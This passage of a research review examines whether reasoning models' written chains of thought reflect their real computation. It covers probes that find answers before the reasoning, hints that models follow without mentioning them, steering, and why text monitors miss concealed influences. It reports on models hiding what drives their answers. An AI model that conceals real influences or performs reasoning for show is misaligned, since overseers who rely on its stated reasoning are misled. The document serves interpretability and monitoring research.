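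Some of the gap may come from the set-up. The probe always has to pick an option and gets credit for lucky guesses, while the monitor is instructed to abstain when in doubt. The researchers also trained the probe on R1's answers to similar questions but only prompted the monitor. A classifier trained on the same unfinished texts would be a fairer comparison. Without one, it is hard to say how much of the monitor's lag comes from information missing from the text and how much from information Gemini overlooked.

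The low early readings on GPQA could also come from a weak probe, which can make a model look undecided, but this can't explain the contrast for R1. Boppana and colleagues trained the probe only on MMLU, and its average accuracy on GPQA fell to 68% for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS. Forced answering, which has no trained parts, gave almost the same rates as the probe for R1.

Forced answering is also better evidence than one of the paper's controls. To check that the attention probe wasn't solving the questions by itself, the researchers trained another probe on random labels, and it predicted R1's answers at chance. But even a probe powerful enough to solve the questions would perform at chance after training on random labels, so the control can't rule out that the original probe was solving them.

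### Backtracking and stopping early

Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "Let me reconsider" and change course. If they did this just as often when their answer was already settled, these turns would be for show. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step where the model corrected itself, had a sudden insight or questioned its earlier reasoning. They then selected the responses in which the probe gave one option at least 90% probability throughout, including 215 of R1's 522 MMLU responses. The marked turns were about half as common in these responses as in the others, at 0.020 against 0.045 per step for R1 and 0.053 against 0.096 for GPT-OSS.

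So the turns are more common when the model is internally uncertain. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts. The numbers don't support this wording, because turns were still about half as frequent in the most settled responses as in the rest.

It is less clear whether shifts and backtracking occur together within a response. If backtracking expresses a change of mind, the probe's reading should change at around the same point. Boppana and colleagues counted a shift whenever the probability of the leading option changed by 20% between two steps, and looked for turns in the reasoning within ten steps. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a shift as in stretches without one. On GPQA it did not, the pattern for GPT-OSS differed from both, and other windows and thresholds changed the results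 substantially. They acknowledge that they found no consistent local relationship. The link between shifts and backtracking therefore holds for whole responses, but it cannot be used to tell whether a particular "Wait" is genuine.

The probe can also save tokens. Its probabilities for R1 are well calibrated, so a researcher can stop the model as soon as the probability of one option passes a threshold and take the probe's answer. The abstract reports that this saves up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA with similar accuracy. The results section gives different figures. A 95% threshold saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and an 80% threshold saved 50% on GPQA, each keeping 97% of the original performance. Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work, also uses the 68% figure in its announcement, *Reasoning Theater*.

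Even on GPQA, where R1's reasoning counted as genuine, half the text could be removed. But text that isn't needed for the answer can still describe the model's process correctly.

### Answers present before the reasoning starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, measured the model's internal state before it had written anything. They tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence about history contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

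Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the residual stream at the colon. From 500 training questions per task, they averaged the activations that came before a "yes" and those that came before a "no", and subtracted:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

A new question's score is the cosine similarity between its activation and $w$. The researchers shuffled whether A or B stood for "yes", so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter.

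The probe's AUROC for predicting whether a model would answer "yes" or "no" was at least 0.988 for every model on anachronisms and social acceptability, between 0.81 and 0.96 on sport, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logic. Logic was also the task where the chain of thought helped most. The larger Gemma model got 65% of the logic questions right without it and 90% with it, while no model gained more than three points on social acceptability. This agrees with the contrast between MMLU and GPQA, and suggests that an answer is harder to detect in advance when the model needs the chain of thought to reach it.

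A probe on a single token worked well here but failed in the experiments with R1, probably because of the token's position. Cox and colleagues always read the same token, just before the reasoning, whereas a probe on R1 had to work at any point in a long text.

### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

Cox and colleagues also tested whether the models use this information. They tried to change the answer by steering, which means adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations while the model writes:

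$$\tilde h_t = h_t + \alpha w$$

They did this in one layer, at every token after the prompt, with strengths $\alpha$ of up to 20 in either direction. They started from questions the model had answered correctly and counted how many answers flipped.

Flipped answers alone would be weak evidence, because a large enough push in any direction can break a model, and a broken model that answers yes-or-no questions at random will flip half its answers. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with random directions of the same length as $w$ and at right angles to it. The share of answers these flipped usually levelled off at around 50%. Steering along $w$ flipped more in every model and on every task. The margin was widest in the two largest models, mainly because random pushes disturbed them less.

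The steered models' reasoning was faulty in two characteristic ways. The first, which Cox and colleagues call confabulation, was to invent a premise that supported the new answer. For example, a model steered towards "yes" on a sports question wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The second, non-entailment, was to draw a conclusion that didn't follow from true premises. One model was told that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand and steered towards "no". It repeated that limes are the cheapest, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

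Both failures help to interpret the steering. An invented premise that fits the new answer suggests that the model can still reason, so the flip isn't just a breakdown. In non-entailment, the reasoning stays correct and only the answer changes, so steering must have changed the answer without first changing the written reasoning. If it had worked through the reasoning instead, $w$ wouldn't represent an answer.

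This is a good argument, but the evidence is messier than the examples. Cox and colleagues had an LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, sort the steered texts, and they reported the labels for a random sample of 200 in order to check its consistency. It found 47 confabulations and 40 cases of non-entailment. Another 108 had both faults at once, false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, which is what a damaged model might well produce. (On a second pass, the judge gave the same label to 81.5% of the sample.)

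Another problem is that Cox and colleagues kept adding $w$ while the model wrote the answer itself, so they may simply have pushed it towards the word "yes" at the last moment. That would produce the non-entailment cases. They concede this and suggest that future work stop the steering just before the answer.

The comparison with random directions makes it very likely that $w$ has a specific effect on the answer. It can't show that the model relies on $w$ without steering, because steering tests what the model responds to, not what it normally uses. Random directions are also a fairly weak control, since an activation has thousands of dimensions and a random direction will rarely line up with anything that affects the model's behavior. A direction with some other known meaning, such as the difference between polite and rude questions, would be a harder test.

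Researchers can also remove information instead of adding it. If deleting the part of the activation that lies along $w$ makes the model lose its answer, the answer depended on that part. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* uses such deletions to cross-check its measure of when a model commits to an answer. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, internal commitment and the arrival of the answer in the text matched on 61.9% of steps on average. Most of the mismatches (58.0%) were "confabulated continuation". *Bypassing the Rationale* instead tests whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. It patches the activations at the chain-of-thought tokens and compares the loss in performance with the loss from matched control patches. If the two losses are about equal, the reasoning tokens have no special importance for the answer.

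Cox and colleagues also tried steering GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length, but without success. The probe's AUROC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even on that task, steering along $w$ flipped hardly any more answers than steering in a random direction. Cox and colleagues speculate that such models may depend more on what they write, though the method may also be too crude for them. The probe could predict the answer, but the researchers couldn't show that the information it read affected that answer. Boppana and colleagues did not report steering experiments on R1 or GPT-OSS 120B, so the causal evidence comes from small models, while the clearest examples of performative reasoning come from large ones.

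### Internal and stated probabilities

Forecasting models are convenient for comparing internals with text because they write out how likely their answer is to be right. A probe can estimate the same probability from the model's internals, so the two numbers can be compared directly. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with the one behind *Reasoning Theater*, studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. This model receives a question about a future event, usually with a few news articles, and writes its reasoning, a short answer and the probability that the answer is right.

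The researchers trained a probe to predict from the activations whether a forecast would turn out correct. They then compared its calibration with that of the stated probabilities. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts forecasts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\rvert$$

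where $n_b$ is the number of forecasts in bin $b$ and $N$ the total. The probe's ECE was 0.044, and that of the stated probabilities was 0.093. When the model stated a probability of about 93%, it was right only 70% of the time.

The probe's better calibration doesn't show that the forecaster held a figure of 70% internally when it wrote 93%. Sarfati and colleagues therefore go too far for this model when they conclude that its overconfidence is less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report. The probe was no better than the stated probabilities at telling right forecasts from wrong ones (AUROC 0.756 against 0.758). Its advantage was in the scale, which it had learned from the outcomes of thousands of past forecasts. Anyone with those outcomes could correct the stated probabilities too, by reading 93% as 70%. The researchers made this kind of correction in a separate experiment on maths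 problems, and for a model trained to state its confidence, the corrected probabilities had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model, is a better example of internal knowledge missing from the text. The probe predicted whether the model's forecasts were right with an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for the model's stated probabilities. The probe still did better after the researchers removed cases where the model had already mentioned a probability in its reasoning.

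The same team tested whether the reasoning shows which evidence mattered. In 1,303 comparisons, they removed one news article from the forecaster's prompt and measured how much its forecast and reasoning changed. The stated probability moved by more than 0.05 in 460 comparisons. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it does between repeated runs of the same prompt. The probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those 107 cases.

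The probe that Sarfati and colleagues call a lie detector estimates how likely the forecast is to be right. The stated probability estimates the same thing, so it is unsurprising that the two move together. The probe can't be used to identify which article caused the change or to judge whether the text should have mentioned it. The 23% figure is also uncertain. The researchers averaged each stated probability over only three runs, so some of the shifts may be due to chance. They measured changes in the reasoning by the overlap of words and characters, which could miss a small but important change.

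The forecaster was much more open about what influenced it when researchers added a misleading article than when they removed a real one. It followed the fake article and cited it on 81.2% of 489 questions, and followed it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. Probes that detect reliance on a hint are meant for cases where the model doesn't mention the hint it followed.

### Following a probe through the reasoning

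Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, used one set of probes to predict whether the response following the reasoning would be harmful, and another to predict whether the solution to a maths problem would be wrong. In 3 to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, the chain of thought and the final response didn't match in harmfulness, for instance because harmless-looking reasoning led to a harmful response.

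The researchers evaluated their probe at every token, which gives a curve they call a probe trajectory. A probe that reads only the current token is useless for this, since its output jumped by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. They therefore first convert each activation into a new vector $z_i$, and at token $t$ the probe reads the highest value that each entry has reached so far:

$$\bar z_t = \max_{i \le t} z_i$$

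Across seven models, this pooled probe had an average AUROC of 0.925 for harmful responses, compared with 0.72 for the last-token probe. LLM judges that read only the reasoning scored between 0.66 and 0.88.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues then trained a second classifier on the shape of the curve, including its average, its trend, how much it fluctuates and where it ends. They tried 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In the 34 combinations where the plain probe's AUROC was below 0.70, using the shape of the curve raised AUROC by 0.217 on average.

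Part of this gain was easy to achieve because some of the plain probes did worse than chance on new data. One scored 0.307, and reversing its verdicts would have raised its score to 0.693. The curve made no significant difference for the mismatched cases, which matter most for faithfulness. With a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, both methods caught roughly 40% of the harmful responses that followed safe-looking reasoning. If 5% of responses were of this kind and the rest were harmless, most of the alarms would be false.

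Predictions of harm kept improving as the model wrote more, but predictions of maths errors were almost as good after 5% of the reasoning as at the end. The maths result could be another case of early commitment, but a probe that detects hard problems could also predict errors before the model has an answer.

### Early answers that the reasoning can still change

A chain of thought isn't necessarily unfaithful just because the model had an answer before writing it. The model may be genuinely checking that answer, as a person might do a sum in their head and then check it on paper.

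It isn't even certain that an early reading means the model has an answer. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) defines the probability of a final answer $a$, given the question $x$ and the first $k$ tokens of reasoning, by averaging over every way $c$ in which the reasoning could continue:

$$p_k(a) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid x, c_{1:k})\; P(a \mid x, c_{1:k}, c)$$

A probe trained to predict the final answer in effect estimates this quantity. Forced answering instead measures what the model would answer if it had to stop reasoning now. For a problem that the model reliably solves in ten steps, $p_k$ can be high from the start while a forced answer is still a guess. In that case, the probe could be detecting a clue that will lead to the answer rather than the answer itself. When the probe and the forced answers agree early, as they did on MMLU, the evidence that the model already holds an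 answer is much stronger than with the probe alone.

In one of R1's MMLU responses, the early answer changed during the reasoning. The question was about the output of a line of code in Python 3. The probe at first favoured option B, which would be right in Python 2, and the probability it gave B rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38 the reasoning text mentioned the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

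Cox and colleagues provide more systematic evidence, though their article presents it mainly as a preliminary check. They took questions that their models had answered correctly and replaced the chain of thought with dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed, so the models mostly didn't need the text. They then replaced the original chain of thought with a slightly altered version that implied the opposite answer. On anachronisms, where the probe had predicted the answers almost perfectly, 52 to 78% of the answers changed. The models had an answer in advance but often abandoned it when the reasoning contradicted it. On social acceptability, only 10 to 38% changed, so the early answers were firmer there.

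For forecasts, reasoning seems to correct very little. Sarfati and colleagues made a larger version of their forecaster answer immediately, and on 67% of the test questions this answer matched the one it gave most often after reasoning. Reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and led to the same wrong answer in 72%. The researchers could therefore skip the reasoning whenever the immediate answer looked settled, which saved 30 to 47% of the tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy. However, an unchanged answer could mean either that the reasoning checked it and found no error or that the reasoning had no influence on it. Distinguishing these would require altering the forecaster's reasoning and seeing whether its answer changes accordingly.

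Whether an early answer is evidence of unfaithful reasoning also depends on what the model writes. One of the anachronism questions has a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone. If a model already leans towards "yes" and then writes that there were no iPhones in 1945, it has probably given its real reason, though late. The monitor in Boppana and colleagues' study records when the text first reveals an answer, but a model can leave its answer unstated until then without denying that it has one.

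R1's remark that it needed to recall the term "New World Order" is more suspicious, because it describes the model's own state and conflicts with the probe's reading. To find out how common such remarks are, researchers could have the monitor mark every expression of doubt and compare each one with the probe's reading at that step. Where the two conflict, they could then alter the reasoning to see whether the answer could still change.

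## Detecting reliance on a hint that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can find an answer early in a model's activations without knowing what caused it. To control one possible cause, they can add a hint to the prompt that points to one option. If the model switches to that option and its chain of thought never mentions the hint, the stated reasoning omits a cause of the answer. Researchers can then train a probe to detect such cases from the activations and compare it with a monitor that reads only text.

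### How often models mention the hint

The experiment builds on Turpin's biased prompts. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask it again with a hint towards a different option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. They keep only the cases where the answer changes to the hinted option, called hint-induced flips, and check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. If 40 of 100 answers flip and 10 of those 40 chains of thought mention the hint, the acknowledgement rate is 25%.

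In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites these figures and reports a similar experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with the same six categories of hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They also varied by category of hint and were lowest for appeals to consistency (35.5%) and suggestions from a person (53.9%).

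A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final replies. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the hint's influence internally and suppress it in their outputs. But the thinking text is itself an output, so the gap shows only that the two texts differ. Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so such rates depend on the classification method.

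For newer models, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, measured following and concealment separately. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 60 graduate-level science questions each. Every model had already shown that it could answer its 60 questions, since a model that is guessing may take a hint for lack of anything better. Their measure is

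$$\Delta = \text{share of questions with concealed following} - \text{share with the same option chosen without a hint}$$

For a simple hint, which gives the answer in a tag next to the question, $\Delta$ ranged from 0.03 for GPT-OSS 120B and Nemotron3-120B to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. With 60 questions, 0.03 is only about two questions, which is close to nothing, but the GPT-5.5 result shows that some recent models still follow hints and conceal it. Models that followed the hint more often didn't consistently conceal it more. Gemini 3 Flash followed the hint most often but was in the middle of the range for concealment, while GPT-5.5 concealed the most and followed only moderately often.

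Dhoot and colleagues also gave hints that the model had to work out, such as a sum in modular arithmetic whose result identifies the option. The rate at which most models followed the hint without saying so then fell to near the level expected with no hint. Opus 4.8 still followed these hints often, but almost always wrote that it was doing so. The usual explanation is that a model can't work out such a hint without writing down the steps. Dhoot and colleagues point out that models may instead avoid using a hint once they have to reason about it openly, and that their experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. Either way, most probe experiments use simple hints, which are the kind that models can most easily use without mentioning them.

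### Labels from runs with and without the hint

The main study of probes for this purpose is Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*. They call it motivated reasoning when a model justifies a hinted answer that it wouldn't otherwise have given. The reasoning text can't supply the label, because whether it can be trusted is what they want to find out. Instead, they compare the model's answers with and without the hint:

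| Answer without the hint | Hint | Answer with the hint | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | Motivated |
| A | B | A | Resistant |
| A | A | A | Aligned |

They planted a hint for each option of every question in turn, so each question supplied several cases. Models rarely moved to a third option. The questions came from four datasets covering exam subjects, algebra, school science and common sense. The models were Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. No question appeared in both the training and the test data.

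A sycophancy hint attributes an answer to an expert. A consistency hint makes it look as if the model had already given the answer, then asks it to explain its reasoning. A metadata hint puts the answer in a tag labelled as the correct choice. Consistency hints produced the most motivated cases and metadata hints the fewest. The model resisted hints most on algebra questions, presumably because it can check the calculation itself.

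Once the model has finished reasoning, resistant cases are easy to recognise because the answer differs from the hint. Motivated and aligned cases are harder to tell apart because the model gives the hinted answer in both. To exclude text that revealed the reliance, Mirtaheri and Belkin dropped every response to a sycophancy or metadata hint if the response contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They didn't apply this filter to consistency hints, so the model may openly refer to its supposed earlier answer in those responses. A request to explain an answer is also a request to justify it, so the consistency results are weaker evidence of concealment than the sycophancy and metadata results.

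### A probe that learns which directions matter

Mirtaheri and Belkin's probe is a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM). It predicts the label of a new activation from the labels of similar training activations, and it learns which differences between activations should count. For two activations $x$ and $x'$, it measures similarity as

$$K_M(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sqrt{(x-x')^\top M\,(x-x')}\right)$$

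where $L$ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance and the matrix $M$ sets the weight of each direction. The predictor $f$ is a weighted sum of the similarities to all training activations. Once the researchers have fitted it, they compute the gradient $\nabla f$ at each of the $N$ training points, which gives the direction in which the prediction changes fastest, and update the matrix:

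$$M_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top$$

Suppose activations had only two entries and the gradient were (2, 0) everywhere. The new $M$ would have a 4 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the next round would compare activations only by their first entries. Mirtaheri and Belkin repeat the two steps ten times.

Unlike a linear probe, the RFM can fit curved boundaries. It usually matched or beat a linear probe on this task, most clearly before the reasoning. For Llama, though, the linear probe did better after the reasoning.

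### The probe against a monitor that reads everything

The monitor was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. It received the hinted prompt, the full chain of thought, the final answer and a description of the hint, then rated from 0 to 1 how likely the monitored model was to have answered differently without the hint.

| Where the probe reads | Cases to separate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| End of the reasoning | Motivated from aligned | Well above the monitor for Qwen and Gemma, slightly above it for Llama |
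| Before the reasoning | Motivated from aligned | About equal to the monitor |
| Before the reasoning | Motivated from aligned or resistant | AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82, with no text for a monitor to read |

Mirtaheri and Belkin plot the AUROC for each model and hint type but don't print the values, so apart from that one range, readers can tell only which AUROCs are higher. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models*, an earlier experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, found that probes could make both kinds of prediction, early in the reasoning and at its end.

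In one case, Qwen answered A to a school science question and switched to B when a tag marked B as correct. Its reasoning supported B without mentioning the tag. The monitor judged that the tag had made no difference, while the probe gave a score of 0.954 for motivated reasoning.

As in Boppana and colleagues' study, the researchers trained the probe but only prompted the monitor, so the result doesn't establish how much information the text lacks. The monitor also had to predict what another model would do in a situation the monitor was never shown.

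Anyone who knows about the hint can also use a simpler test, which is to delete the hint and ask the question again. Mirtaheri and Belkin got their labels this way. A probe would be most useful for influences that nobody has identified, since those can't be deleted. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that they still have to test their probing method on less explicit forms of bias and outside multiple-choice questions.

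### Steering a model to mention the hint

If a model's activations differ between texts that mention a hint and texts that don't, adding that difference to its activations might make it more likely to mention the hint. Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots (2026) tried this on reasoning models in an ICLR workshop paper, *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*. They could predict faithfulness from activations in middle-to-late layers, and steering achieved "recovery" of up to 46% with side effects below 5%. Vectors built from texts the model hadn't written worked about as well as those built from its own.

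Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, explain that recovery counts only texts that were unfaithful before steering. Texts that stop mentioning the hint appear separately, among the side effects. They preferred the net change over all texts:

$$\Delta_{\text{ack}} = \frac{n_{\text{gained}} - n_{\text{lost}}}{n}$$

where $n_{\text{gained}}$ counts the texts that mention the hint only with steering and $n_{\text{lost}}$ those that mention it only without.

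Steering can add many mentions of a hint and still produce a small net gain. With Gemma-3 12B on the graduate science questions, averaged over four hints, 47% of texts mentioned the hint before steering. Steering added a mention to roughly 40% of the texts that lacked one and removed it from about 29% of the texts that had one. As shares of all texts, these are about 21% and 14%, for a net gain of about 7 percentage points. Occhipinti and colleagues' low side effects suggest that their steering was better targeted, though "up to 46%" describes their best setting.

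Of the three models Nguyen and colleagues tested, only the largest, Gemma-3 12B, improved reliably with steering. Its best result was on the broad MMLU exam questions, with a hint from a Stanford professor. Mentions of the hint rose from 62% to 89%, and hidden use, the share of answers that matched the hint without mentioning it, fell from 31% to 5%. The model chose the hinted option about as often as before (35%, up from 32%), so steering didn't work by making the hint more persuasive.

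Whether steering made the reasoning more truthful is less clear. The figures imply that the share of texts mentioning the professor's suggestion also rose among those that did *not* end in the hinted answer, from about 59% to about 86%. Some of those texts may accurately describe rejecting the suggestion. But the numbers would be the same if steering made the model more likely to mention anything in the prompt, or to report an influence that the hint did not have.

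A steering vector built for one hint worked about as well on a second hint as a vector built for the second. A vector optimised towards a sentence about considering the hints in the problem, without naming a particular one, also did about as well. Across the four hints, how well a probe predicted mentions did not indicate how well steering worked. Nguyen and colleagues warn that they chose the layer separately for each setting, using an overfitted probe, and that they never checked their single LLM judge against human judgements.

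*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness (2026)* compares how often Llama-3.1-8B's answers change when the model is steered along an "unfaithful" direction and along a random direction of equal size. At the largest positive strength, the unfaithful direction changed 22% of 51 answers and the random one changed 8%. At the largest negative strength, the unfaithful direction changed 16% and the random one changed 20%. The paper describes this as weak causal evidence, which seems right.

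### Whether omission proves unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought isn't necessarily unfaithful because it doesn't mention the hint. In their view, it may only be incomplete, and the hint may have influenced the answer through the reasoning that the model wrote. An Alignment Forum post, *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, similarly argues that sentences in a chain of thought usually serve a purpose, and mentioning the hint may not help with it.

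To test whether omissions are just a matter of limited space, Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 chains of thought per question. If $n$ of them lead to the hinted answer and $c$ of those mention the hint, the probability that at least one of $k$ samples mentions it is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

This reached almost 0.9 at $k = 16$ for Gemma-3 4B with the professor hint. It barely rose for the smaller models when the hint was in metadata or when black squares marked the answer. They conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, and say that a steady rise with $k$ doesn't fit the idea that faithful texts occur at random.

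This argument doesn't work, because the probability of at least one mention rises with $k$ whenever mentions are possible. If every text independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, faithful@16 would be about 0.9. The flat curves could reflect a chance of mention near zero. The experiment does show that the same model, given the same question and hint, can produce both texts that mention the hint and texts that don't, but a user who receives a single text that omits the hint is no better informed.

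Their other test is more convincing. They ran each question with and without the hint, kept both chains of thought, and swapped them. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given prompt $x$ and reasoning $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the hinted prompt and the reasoning written under it. Averaged over questions,

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

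The direct effect is the change in the probability of the hinted answer when the prompt includes the hint but the model keeps the reasoning it wrote without the hint. The indirect effect is the change when the prompt leaves out the hint but includes the reasoning the model wrote with it. For example, if the probability is 0.05 with neither the hint nor the new reasoning, 0.35 with only the hint and 0.45 with only the new reasoning, the direct effect is 0.30 and the indirect effect is 0.40.

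With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three tasks, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint. It was sometimes larger than the direct effect. The direct effect was usually larger with metadata hints, and the indirect effect was usually larger with black squares. The reasoning often favored the hinted answer by making the other options less likely. With metadata hints, however, Qwen-3-32B's reasoning lowered the probability of the hinted answer, so the hint must have acted mainly by another route.

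These results show that a chain of thought that leaves out the hint can still influence the answer, but not that it gives the model's real reasons. The model conditions on its own text as it continues, so an argument written to defend answer B will make B more likely. A rationalisation can therefore have a large indirect effect, and a more persuasive one should have a larger effect.

Leaving out a hint that influenced the answer is a serious omission for anyone watching for bad influences, however the hint had its effect. But the written steps may still be true and may still have contributed to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava add that mentioning a hint is also weak evidence that the model relied on it, since a model can mention a hint that had no effect.

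The judge that Zaman and Srivastava used to find mentions of the hint was poor, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. Its false positives and false negatives would nearly cancel in the overall rate, but they make the labels of single texts unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and unlearning tests on texts that didn't contain the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

### Presence, influence and concealment

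A probe trained on hint experiments could be detecting that a hint is present, that the hint changed the answer, or that the stated reasoning leaves out the hint's effect. Training labels often don't distinguish between these.

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained a probe to recover which option the hint had named. At the end of the reasoning, the probe was right more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma in every setting. It worked even when the model had rejected the hint, so finding the hint in the activations does not show whether it affected the answer. In Qwen's responses to one set of questions, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to chance in the middle and 95% at the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. However, as with R1's answers, a probe on a single token can miss information that the model keeps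 at other tokens.

Every case the main probe sorts contains a hint, so detecting a hint's presence can't explain the probe's success. But the probe could also succeed without detecting the hint's influence. Cox and colleagues found that a model's answer can often be read from its activations before it starts to reason. If the activations encode both the hinted option and the option the model itself favours, a probe can separate motivated from aligned cases by checking whether the two match. This comparison is useful for prediction, but it doesn't measure how the hint affects the answer.

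A probe meant to detect reliance on a hint could also be detecting whether the answer is wrong. Suppose a model gets 80% of four-option questions right without a hint and, when a hint names an option it would not have chosen, is equally likely to follow it whichever option that is. In aligned cases, where the model would have chosen the hinted option anyway, the final answer is right 80% of the time. In motivated cases, where the hint changed the answer, it is right only if the model would have been wrong and the hint named the right option, which happens about 7% of the time. A probe that detected only wrong answers would then separate the two kinds of case with an AUROC of about 0.87. Researchers could rule this out by comparing only aligned and motivated cases in which the hinted option is wrong. Mirtaheri and Belkin mention that correct and misleading hints may work differently but leave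 the comparison to future work.

The labels are also imperfect. Each is based on one run with the hint and one without, but even a harmless change to a prompt can change the answer. A model that would have reached the same answer without the hint may also have relied on it instead of working through the question. Replacing the hint with an irrelevant sentence of similar length would show how many answers change just because the prompt did, and repeated runs would make it possible to measure the change in an answer's probability instead of assigning a yes-or-no label.

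Detecting concealment requires training a probe on examples of a model relying on a hint both with and without mentioning it. For sycophancy and metadata hints, Mirtaheri and Belkin removed the texts that mention the hint, so their probe can't have learned this distinction. Nguyen and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a text mentions the hint, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.98 on MMLU but only 0.61 to 0.70 on the graduate science questions. However, they included cases where the model hadn't followed the hint, so a text that doesn't mention the hint may come from a case where the model didn't rely on it.

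| What the probe should detect | Cases to compare | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Prompts with a hint and prompts with an irrelevant sentence | The question and the final answer |
| Influence | Answers that the hint changed and answers it left alone | The hinted option, the final answer and whether it is right |
| Concealment | Texts that mention the hint and texts that don't | The question, the hint and the fact that the hint changed the answer |

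Data for the concealment comparison would be easy to collect for some hints, because Zaman and Srivastava's repeated samples for the same question include some reasoning that mentions the hint and some that doesn't. A probe for concealment should score the two kinds differently, unlike a probe for influence, which should score them the same.

Training can also change hint-following and concealment in opposite directions. Dhoot and colleagues tested successive versions of the open model OLMo-3. The model followed hints most often after training on example responses, but it was also most open about doing so at that stage. It often worked out the right answer, noted the conflict with the hint, and explicitly gave in to the hint. After the next stage, training on preferred responses, it followed hints less often but concealed their influence more, reworking its argument until it arrived at the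 hinted answer. A probe that tracked hint-following would have shown an improvement at that stage, despite the increase in concealment.

In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained a small Gemma model to use hints without saying so. The model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without them, and it never mentioned the hints. It almost certainly both relies on hints and hides that it does, but because it always does the two together, we couldn't tell whether a probe trained on this model alone had learned to detect the reliance or the hiding. Separating them would require a second model trained to use the same hints and say so.

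## Comparing traced circuits with the written reasoning steps

A probe can show that a model's activations contain a hint or an early answer, but not what the model did with that information. Researchers use circuit tracing to attempt to reconstruct, as a graph, the intermediate steps by which a model arrived at a token. A chain of thought also presents a series of steps, so researchers could in principle compare the two. They found through such a comparison that Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was false, but they had to read the graphs by hand. Two research groups have since automated the analysis of such graphs, one to find wrong reasoning steps and the other to find unfaithful chains of thought.

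### From a model to an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method in detail. The main obstacle is the MLPs, because a single neuron in them usually takes part in many unrelated computations. The researchers therefore train a transcoder, a network that imitates an MLP using features that are easier to interpret. Where a sparse autoencoder uses its features to rebuild the vector it receives, a transcoder uses them to predict what the MLP will do with that vector:

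$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,a$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream before the MLP, $a$ holds the feature activations, $\sigma$ sets the small ones to zero, and $\hat y$ is the approximation of the MLP's output. Replacing every MLP with a transcoder gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones.

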